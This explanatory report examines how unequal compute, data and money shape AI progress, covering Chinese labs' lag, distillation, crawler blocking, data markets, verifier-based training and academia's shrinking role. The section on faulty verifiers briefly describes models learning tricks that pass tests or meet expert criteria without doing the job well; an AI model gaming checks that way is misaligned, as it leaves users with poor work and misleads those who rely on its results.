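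On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

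The timing of releases gives the second account some support. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, less than two months after the closed model whose score it matched. Moonshot had little time to collect answers from that model, train on them and test the result, although it could have used answers from earlier models.

### Chinese developers under chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers provide the best available evidence on whether having less compute causes a lasting delay. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%. If compute alone determined the lag, and a fixed budget went 3.9 times further each year, this sevenfold difference would put China about 17 months behind. The 23-fold difference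 between OpenAI's and Z.ai's R&D budgets would imply a lag of more than two years. The measured lag is three to seven months on most tests.

The same is true of individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's GPT-5 had come out almost six months earlier with a very similar score and, by a more speculative estimate, 11 times the compute. At the usual rate of progress, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. Distillation, good engineering or an error in the GPT-5 estimate could explain some of the rest. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than either model but may have used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which suggests that leaders don't all use their compute equally well.

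This evidence is limited because China's share would not include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the chip controls changed several times, and nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without them. Fogelson and colleagues expect chip controls to delay a rival on abilities that have a ceiling, and to hold it back permanently only on abilities that have none.

A lab that can catch up with the leaders may still be unable to overtake them. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the AGI-Next conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American labs had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs. He said OpenAI put much of its compute into next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. He gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to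 five years. Lin had an interest in asking for more chips, but his account fits what has happened since. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind, and the first model to reach each new level has usually been American.

### Reasons the lead may be longer than it looks

All these lags start from the day a closed model becomes public, but a lab may have had the model for months by then, or may never release it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software attacks on its own, and gave access only to selected security teams. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. So the general public got these abilities from a Chinese company five months after Anthropic's announcement, while Anthropic's staff had had them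 since before April. Researchers inside a lab are ahead of outsiders by the public lag plus however long the lab waited to release its model.

Outsiders may also struggle to buy enough of the models that are on sale. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if all 3.4 million of them, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, ran Kimi K2.6. Agents make requests with long inputs, which reduce output because a chip goes back to its stored record of the input for every token it writes. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output, 6 billion with 25,000, and only 500 million with 128,000.

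Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. At the high estimate, demand would overtake capacity for medium-length requests in under five months and would already exceed capacity for the longest ones. At the low estimate, there is no shortage yet. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because token counts mix large and small models. Its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) later estimated faster growth in the capacity to run agents, but still less than half the growth in demand.

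If compute runs short, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. Prices have moved in both directions so far. Anthropic listed Opus 4.7 at $25 per million output tokens in April and charged $50 for Fable 5 from June, then cut the price to $40 with Fable 5.2 in November. List prices also don't reflect usage caps or waiting times. A frontier lab can decide how many of its chips go to its own agents and how many to customers, while a university can only buy what is left.

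Leaders may also pull ahead by using their own models to do research. If METR is right that AI has doubled the pace at which Anthropic improves its models, the company benefits from its best models before anyone else can use them. As long as Anthropic keeps the methods behind these gains secret, followers are in the position of the developer above who gets only half the algorithmic progress.

Having customers can be another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may keep training their models on feedback from users, while open-weight developers usually don't see how people use their models. It also suggests that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, since a developer needs revenue to pay for the next model.

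### How a constant lag can hide a growing lead

The amount of work that fits into a month is rising, so a rival with a constant lag in months falls further behind in work done. For example, if a leader's agents solve 10 open problems this year and the number they solve doubles every year, a rival that stays three months behind misses being first on 2 or 3 problems this year and about 20 three years from now.

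Something like this may already be happening in mathematics. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the closed models of 1 September, a lag of 93 days. Within that period, OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes work (1 September) and Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (20 November). The best American open-weight model was about six months behind, and 32 of the 100 open problems in Binder's ranking were resolved in the past six months. A group with only open models could have had the same ideas and still reached a problem after it had been resolved. The labs may also have used models better than any on sale, which would make the real lag longer.

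Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Users of open models still gain a lot, since each task becomes cheap once an open model can do it.

How much a lab loses by coming second depends on the kind of discovery. Once a lab publishes a proof, anyone can build on it, and the second group loses only the credit. But a lab that finds a better training method can keep it secret and use it to train its next model, which helps to find the next method. A rival that is only three months behind on public tests may not know that either method exists.

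## Whether compute can make up for a shortage of data

A rival that learns a leader's training method still needs data to train on. Language model developers use four main kinds, which differ a lot in who can get them.

Public text is text that a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, can collect without logging in. Private collections, such as newspaper archives and patients' records, belong to someone who can license or withhold them. Product records show people using software, for example a customer's conversation with a chatbot or the steps an accountant takes in a spreadsheet. A reinforcement learning environment is a practice task for a model. It consists of software to work in, a goal, and a verifier, which is a program that checks whether the model reached the goal.

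### The forecast that public text would run out

The best-known forecast of a data shortage is *Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated when developers would be training on all the useful public text, and updated their figures in 2024.

One estimate of the amount of text on the indexed web starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation over plausible ranges for these uncertain inputs gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

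Much of that text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10–40% of it without hurting their models, and that training on the same text several times helps as much as having three to five times as much text. If 20% is usable and repetition gives a fourfold gain, 510 trillion tokens become about 400 trillion, which is their estimate of the effective stock.

The largest training datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The researchers combined this with a second projection, based on how much compute developers could afford, and got a median date of 2028 for reaching 400 trillion, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

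That range has now begun, but public text has probably not run out. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of C operations should use about √(20C/6) tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which implies 4.4 trillion tokens, about 1% of the stock. Grok 4 may have used 86 times as much compute, which implies about 41 trillion tokens, or a tenth of the stock. Actual datasets could be larger, because developers often train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run. Grok 4's could also be smaller, because some of its compute probably went to reinforcement learning, which doesn't use up text in this way. The leading labs don't publish the figures.

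Labs have also changed what they train on. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile of a company that supplies training data, describes a shift from fixed text datasets to expert feedback and practice environments. Villalobos and colleagues had similarly expected that developers would probably adopt other sources before text ran out.

A text shortage would affect the richest developers first. By the same rule, a university researcher who trained one model on four A100s for a year would use about 180 billion tokens. A single release of FineWeb, an open dataset of filtered web pages, holds about that many, and the stock of text is over 2,000 times larger.

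### Websites that close to crawlers

Developers may not be allowed to use all the text that exists. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may visit and which pages they may copy. Crawlers can ignore the file, but studies in 2025 found that those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Common Crawl is a non-profit archive of web pages, and most open text datasets come from it.

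Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, used saved copies in the Internet Archive to track websites' robots.txt files and terms of service month by month from 2016 to April 2024. They studied about 3,950 sites that were the largest sources of three open datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, along with 10,000 sites chosen at random.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. Terms of service restricted about half of all tokens, although most crawlers ignore those terms.

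Newer counts use different samples. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited websites. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports what share of the sites its tracker crawls disallow each bot.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Block OpenAI's training crawler | Block Common Crawl |
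|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from C4's largest sites | 25.9% | 13.3% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | The million most visited sites | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| IPTC | 2026 | Sites in its tracker, probably mostly publishers | About 38% | 41.3% |

The samples differ too much for the table to show a trend. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews an earlier count in which blocking surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but rising number of sites invited AI crawlers.

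Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4% of those rated low. They also found that over 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb selected for educational value, came from pages that Common Crawl is no longer allowed to visit.

Even so, the share of FineWeb good enough for the educational subset rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so by that measure the average quality of new text has not fallen. But the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 one. Datasets that researchers have already downloaded don't shrink when a site closes, so researchers mainly lose recent text, especially good journalism.

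Blocking crawlers also lets publishers sell access to text that was free. The Wall Street Journal, The Times and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and block others. A university that relies on Common Crawl has no such deal, and Longpre and colleagues count academic researchers among the "secondary victims" of a dispute mostly between publishers and companies.

Companies that run search engines have a different advantage. Cloudflare, which handles traffic between websites and their visitors for more than 20% of web domains, sells tools that block crawlers. According to its *Google's AI advantage*, nearly seven times as many sites using its tool blocked crawlers such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's as blocked Googlebot, because a site that blocks Googlebot disappears from Google's search results. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15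 September Cloudflare would treat crawlers used for both search and training as training crawlers, unless a site's owner objected. From the same date, new sites on its network block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements.

### Three ways to turn compute into data

The simplest way to turn compute into data is to have a model write text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The yearly figure is close to their estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, so the quantity of text isn't the obstacle.

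A model can't write training data containing facts it never learned. A follower can get those facts by distilling a stronger model, as MiniMax allegedly did with more than 13 million exchanges taken from Claude, but the leader has no stronger model to distill.

Repeated training on generated text can also lose information. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency generates 10,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) that none of them contains the fact, in which case a new model trained only on those documents would have no example of it. After several rounds, the text becomes more uniform and less like what people write. Mixing in human text at each round reduces the problem because it puts the rare facts back.

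A second way is to have one model grade another's answers. The developer's model writes several answers to a question, a grader model scores them against a list of criteria, and training favours those that score highest. Experts usually write the criteria. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows Katya, a writer who lost her work to AI and then took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data. She and several hundred others invented questions that users might ask, wrote ideal answers, and listed what made them ideal. Each task took hours. A model can then apply the list to any number of answers for the price of the tokens. But if the grader shares the answering model's mistakes, it will score them highly and training will reinforce them.

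The third way to make up for scarce data is practice in environments. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system for board games, learned by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from generated data alone. In both cases fixed rules determined whether a move or a proof was good, so the systems were not trained to repeat their mistakes.

### One pipeline, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a model that is better at fixing bugs in software.

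1. The developer finds 10,000 bugs that people have already fixed in public programs and restores each program to its state just before the fix.
2. It packages each program with a description of the bug and the tests that the programmers used to confirm their fix. Those tests are the verifier.
3. The model works on each bug as an agent, 16 times over, making 160,000 attempts.
4. The tests run on every attempt, which scores one if it passes them all and zero if it doesn't.
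5. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. The developer drops bugs that the model always or never fixes, because they give it nothing to compare.
6. The improved model starts again on harder bugs.

If each attempt takes an hour, it costs about $3 at the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, so the round costs $480,000. If 30% of attempts pass, the developer gets 48,000 tested solutions at $10 each. A lab would pay less because it runs its own model.

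Records of people's work cost far more than data a model generates. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data market, puts the price of one record of a user's behaviour at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440). A record of a whole piece of office work can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). The comparison isn't exact, because a person's record may show a way of working that the model would never have tried. Still, compute is a cheap source of data when a task has a good verifier.

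But verifiers are often bad. Suppose the tests accept every correct fix but also some wrong ones. The table shows how many of the accepted fixes would be wrong.

| Attempts that are correct | Accepted solutions that are wrong, if tests pass 10% of wrong attempts | Accepted solutions that are wrong, if tests pass 1% of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 2% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% |
| 3% | 76% | 24% |
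| 1% | 91% | 50% |

Harder tasks need better verifiers. A test that works well for easy bugs can let through mostly bad data on hard ones, and training on that data makes the tricks that passed more common in the next round.

Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that developers long used to compare coding models. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using it after an audit of 138 tasks found faults in 59.4% of them, and that OpenAI said many of the tests rejected correct solutions. If the audit concentrated on tasks that models kept failing, the rate for the whole set would be lower. But the set had been carefully checked, so tasks that vendors produce quickly probably have faults at least as often.

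Most work has no verifier. According to ifeng, a computer can check whether code runs, but there is no objective test for a good financial analysis or a good advertisement. Criteria written by experts only partly fill that gap, because a model can learn to meet them without doing the job well.

### What labs spend on data

Nobody publishes good statistics on the trade in training data. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature from December 2025, roughly estimates that labs spent more than $10 billion on it that year, and that about five companies spent most of that. Split evenly among five companies, $10 billion would be $2 billion each, a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2025.

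The data supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Together they paid Mercor roughly $560 million, about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the same six months. Mercor is only one of several large suppliers, but compute is clearly a larger expense than data.

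Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts. The top rate is $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 hours of a lawyer's work would cost $400,000, which would be negligible for a lab but would use up most of a university research grant.

Data vendors use a lot of compute. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. So some of the data labs buy is model output that experts have guided or checked.

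Environments are a newer market. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes start-ups that build imitations of programs such as Salesforce and Excel for models to practise in. Spending on environments is hard to separate from other data spending. The only figure for a single lab comes from a press report, summarised in AllMind's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*, that Anthropic had considered spending over $1 billion on them.

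Paying people to write new text can't replace the public web. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as Common Crawl holds. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying people makes sense only when a small amount of very good data is enough, as in the later stages of training.

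### What academics can get for free

Academics have more public text than they can use. C4 covers about 16 million web domains, RefinedWeb 33 million and Dolma 45 million, and anyone can download them. RefinedWeb extracted about 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Models trained on that text beat models trained on hand-picked collections.

Some verifiers are free too, including Lean and the tests that come with public software, which a group can turn into practice tasks as in the pipeline above. But the practice still needs compute. Sixteen attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost $24,000 at the same $3 an hour, though an open-weight model would be cheaper. A group that trains on a public test can also no longer use it to measure progress.

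Open product records are much scarcer. WildChat, the set that Longpre and colleagues used, contains a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators collected them by running a website that passed people's questions to OpenAI's models, so in effect they gave people tokens in exchange for records. If an average conversation contains 1,000 words of answers, the 100 billion words a day that OpenAI's models produced in 2024 came from 100 million conversations a day, and WildChat equals about 15 minutes of that traffic.

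Those conversations contain information that the web lacks. Longpre and colleagues had a model sort 1,000 of them and found that over 30% asked for creative writing, such as stories and role-play, and under 1% concerned news. By contrast, news sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sources. WildChat's users were not typical, because they came through a website for programmers, but a developer with only web data would have had a poor idea of what people wanted.

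### Whether data is a barrier of its own

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) lists data, compute and talent among the reasons private companies now lead AI research. The American researchers surveyed in 2022 reported giving up projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. These are good reasons to treat data as a separate obstacle from compute.

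Money can buy most of the data that frontier labs now train on, though, and vendors sell to competing labs. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report described in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor will open an Asian office next year, partly to win more of this business. Palazzolo doubts that the vendors have any lasting advantage over each other, and says that Anthropic has tried many of them. Some buyers pay for exclusive rights, Huxiu reports. This would keep a particular dataset from rivals, but not the method of making it.

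Checking whether data is worth buying also takes compute. Huxiu says that developers have begun to test purchases with ablations, training a model with and without a batch of data to see whether the batch helped. They have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor. A university that can't afford both training runs has to rely on the seller's claims about the data.

Product records are harder to buy. App companies do sell them, and Huxiu describes the founder of a profitable app who was tempted when he heard what DeepSeek and other developers would pay. But those records show people using other software. Only the company that runs a chatbot sees what its users asked, which answers they rejected and where its agents got stuck. To collect these records, a company needs a product that people choose, which usually takes a good model and enough chips to serve it. A lead in compute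 can therefore become a lead in data, but nobody has published a measurement of how much these records improve a model.

User conversations may also let a company learn from pages that its training crawler can't visit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a site blocks OpenAI's training crawler but lets ChatGPT fetch pages for a user, the text can appear in the conversation. A company that trained on its users' conversations without filtering them would then train on that text too.

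The largest private stores of text belong to social networks and messaging services. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social networks together hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging services about the same. Using all of it would delay a text shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. These companies' main advantage is probably knowing how people behave rather than having more text.

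Compute can't supply measurements that nobody has taken. A model can write a million realistic patient histories, but they won't show whether a new drug works, because the answer isn't in anything the model has read. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from observations or real experiments to go beyond what people know. Biology already produces such data in bulk. They cite a forecast of 2 to 40 million terabytes of genomic data a year by 2025, though it is unclear how much of it would help a language model. A hospital or laboratory that holds such measurements can sell access, and a frontier lab can pay more than a university can.

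## What unequal resources do to the field

Frontier labs can outbid universities for researchers and data. Their lead in compute also affects which questions academics study, how committees compare careers, and how much outsiders can learn about the most capable models. Researchers have measured part of this by counting models, papers and job moves, but the claims about hiring and training are mostly forecasts.

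### Who builds the large models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, company teams working alone built about 81%. The sample came from a database of about 650 notable models and included those that had set a record, mattered historically or collected many citations. It excluded models that qualified only because many people used them, since companies have more users.

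The gap between companies and universities was widest for models that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data, such as language models. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. The largest such model from an academically led team, ProtT5-XXL, was trained on protein sequences using US government supercomputers. It used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

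Newer counts show the same pattern. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a list kept by Epoch AI. Academia produced one, and joint teams produced five. The company share in 2024 was nearly 90%, and Allen and Taufer report that Epoch AI found no notable academic models that year. Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, looking for record results and high citation counts. Compute helps most with setting records, so the list probably overstates companies' share of all models built.

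Universities still produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11% from companies, by Stanford HAI's count. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, but only six of the top 100 of 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, although other researchers engage with those papers more than before. These declines probably mean that companies are publishing less of their research, though they could also be doing less research worth citing.

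The change has also widened the gap between top universities and the rest. Ahmed and Wahed found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at major AI conferences after 2012, while other universities fell behind the firms.

### Which questions academics choose

Besiroglu and colleagues studied whether compute affects the choice of topic, using about 1.2 million papers published between 2012 and 2021 in the 25 largest areas of machine learning. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale". When these words became 10% more common in an area, the share of its papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling.

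The word count is a rough measure, since an abstract can mention memory or scale without describing a large experiment. The academic share of papers on a topic can also fall because companies start publishing on it, even if academics write as many papers as before.

The evidence is clearer that academics began to study models that companies had trained. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of papers about BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than tripled to 65, or about 3% of the programme. The practice has since spread. Hao and colleagues collected foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024, about three quarters of them from academia. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most used in these papers. Only 13% of the papers focused on pre-training, while about 36% adapted a finished model and 49% studied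 how models run.

Downloading a model saves a university the cost of the final training run, but it makes the university's research depend on what companies decide to release. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that this gives companies some influence over research priorities. When a company releases a model, researchers who build on it test and improve the company's design for free, and they have less reason to develop a competing one.

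People often reply that scarcity is good for academics because it pushes them towards theory, evaluation and efficient methods that companies neglect. Allen and Taufer write that academic researchers have often responded creatively to shortages and developed ideas that others later scaled up. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, lists efficient methods, small models and applications as work that groups with little compute can still do. Neither source gives data to support these claims.

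Some evidence supports parts of the reply. One respondent to the 2022 survey of US researchers deliberately chose questions that needed little compute. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies that found AI research narrowing to a small number of tasks and methods, especially in papers from companies and mixed teams, so academic work does seem more varied. Work that needs little compute can also be valuable, as Muon showed.

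However, this doesn't show that scarcity produced the variety. Academics can choose their own questions, and people who prefer theory may be the ones who stay in academia. Hao and colleagues found that GPU use was fairly even across academic and company papers and across most kinds of study, and significantly higher only in pre-training. Showing that scarcity itself changes what people study would require comparing similar researchers before and after they got more GPUs, which none of these studies did.

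If low budgets do produce good ideas, conferences could make more room for low-budget work. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, proposes benchmark tracks for entrants with little compute. The NanoGPT speedrun already works somewhat like this, because every entrant uses the same eight-chip setup.

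### Other sciences use small, old models

Most scientists who use AI don't do AI research, and for them the relevant gap is between the models that developers build and the models that scientists use. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with a catalogue of 1,629 foundation models and 522,248 papers that cite them. Papers often cite a model without using it, so the researchers had a language model read the text around each citation and classify whether the paper mentioned, used or retrained the model. They then corrected for the classifier's errors.

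The share of scientific papers that used or retrained a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to about 1.5% in 2024. It was 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science. In 2024 nearly three quarters of the models scientists used had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three quarters of the models developers built had a billion or more. The average model in use was 5.4 times as large as the average new model in 2015, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average one in use.

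Trišović and colleagues suggest that cost and technical difficulty explain much of this. They also found that papers using a model ten times as large appeared in journals with an impact factor 0.9 points higher and got 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for year and field. Both findings fit the idea that a shortage of compute holds science back, but neither proves it. Vision models account for 62% of the use they counted, and a biologist may need only a small one to count cells. Well-funded groups may also run larger models and publish in better journals without the larger models being the reason they do.

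Scientists typically used models that were three to six years old, while open-weight models lag the best closed ones by three to ten months. A much newer free model was therefore nearly always available, which suggests that access isn't the main limit. Scientists' habits and training, the need to compare with earlier results and the slow pace of publication probably explain more of the delay than a lack of GPUs does.

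The study stops in 2024 and misses models that scientists used without citing them, so it offers little evidence about agents that write analysis code. It does show a change in who controls the tools. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have been open, but between 2020 and 2023 the use of closed models grew 423% a year, compared with 24% for open ones. Scientists can retrain an open model on their own data and keep a copy, but with a closed one they depend on the seller's prices and rules.

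### Who moves to companies

In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies and about the same share went to academia. By 2022, 70.7% went to companies and 20% to academia, according to ifeng's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The same article describes a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research that tracked about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, and about 70% of those who moved were still at a company five years later.

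Pay is one reason researchers leave universities for companies. Pay for the top 1% of AI researchers at companies rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year, while pay for the top 1% at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Compute is another reason. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, compute and budget that safety research on frontier models requires. In the same week that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100 GPUs, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000 (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024, *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*).

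Pay and compute rose together, so we can't tell from the job moves which matters more. Companies are also hiring from other fields, which suggests that compute isn't the only draw. Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors between May and July 2026, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), and economists rarely train large models. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, also worries about losing faculty. She cited the labs' data and upcoming share sales as well as their compute, according to *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026).

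Few professors are involved. A rough count by The Atlantic, relayed by ifeng, found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. But they tend to come from strong departments, and each supervises students. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张) summarises The Information's July report on the 2026 departures. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, for example, joined Meta's AI division. One of his doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, who leads Berkeley's computing college, warned that such moves weaken open AI in the West, because the labs that hire these people mostly build closed models.

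Joey Gonzalez, another Berkeley professor, told The Information that in a healthy system academics spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to their students. He expects most colleagues now on leave at AI labs to stay there, because it is hard to give up a lab's resources and return to graduate students with very little equipment.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021. The longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited and less novel their papers became. This may be partly because companies keep the best work private, so the finding doesn't show that these people did worse research.

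In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue that if professors and students keep leaving for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They acknowledge the resources they gave up. At OpenAI, they write, the median researcher's agents do 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour, and staff use models months before the public does. The other common reason for staying in academia is independence, since professors with tenure have much less to fear when they publish criticism. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a critical paper on large language models, after which one of its Google co-authors reportedly lost their job.

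### Whether hiring will reward the budget

Researchers who stay in academia compete for jobs and promotion with people who have larger budgets. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect hiring committees to give people credit for results that came from their token budgets.

Their argument assumes that a larger budget buys more results. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it for research agents by varying only the budget. The nearest evidence concerns GPUs, where the reward has been small. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that 85.5% of the language-processing papers with the most GPU capability were not among the most-cited tenth, and that most highly cited papers had less GPU capability. Hao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 613 that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, a machine learning conference. The accepted papers used more GPUs on average,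 but the two distributions were very similar.

Publication counts should respond more directly to tokens than citations did to GPUs, because agents can write whole papers, while GPUs make experiments larger. However, the experiment by Gusev and Bernal Neira also suggests a limit. At $800 a month, which most professors could find, their agents produced more than the two of them could check in half a year. Beyond this point, extra tokens add little to the records of researchers who release only what they have checked. If researchers also release unchecked work, those who check least may have the longest publication lists.

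Grant funding is a precedent for budgets affecting careers. Allen and Taufer say that universities often treat winning grants as a sign of research excellence. Rich institutions can offer proposal staff, equipment and time away from teaching, which help their researchers win grants, and the grants pay for more of the same. Allen and Taufer draw on their own experience and a survey of faculty views, and they call for data on how common this cycle is. Competition for grants is also getting harder. In fiscal year 2025, the US National Science Foundation's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the success rate for proposals fell from 26% to 19%.

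Gusev and Bernal Neira want institutions to stop counting papers and to judge results by whether they are correct, new and useful, and by how thoroughly someone has checked them. This would remove the reward for publishing many papers, but researchers with larger budgets would still produce more correct results. Gusev and Bernal Neira don't know whether a committee could ever separate a person's contribution from the effect of their budget.

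### Tokens instead of students

The same paper predicts that research groups will spend money on tokens that they would once have spent on students. Junior researchers usually learn a field by doing small, well-defined parts of someone else's project, and agents can now do many of those parts. A group with a fixed budget that wants the most results will therefore hire one experienced person to set the direction and spend the rest on computation. Each group saves money on junior researchers, but if every group does this, the field will have no experienced people in a generation.

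A group has to choose between a PhD student and agents only if it can make good use of many agents at once. Suppose a student costs the group $80,000 a year in stipend, tuition and overheads. At the Fable 5.2 rates used earlier, an agent that works office hours costs about $6,200 a year. The group could buy about 13 agents for the cost of the student, or keep the student and add one agent for 8% more.

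The amount of work a research group can check limits how many tokens it can use. By the earlier calculation, careful review of one of Gusev and Bernal Neira's papers costs about five times as much as its tokens. A group limited by checking needs more people who can judge results. Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that students can help much, because agents work across many subfields and beginners don't know enough to catch their mistakes. Whether students can help therefore depends on how quickly they learn to check work they could not have produced.

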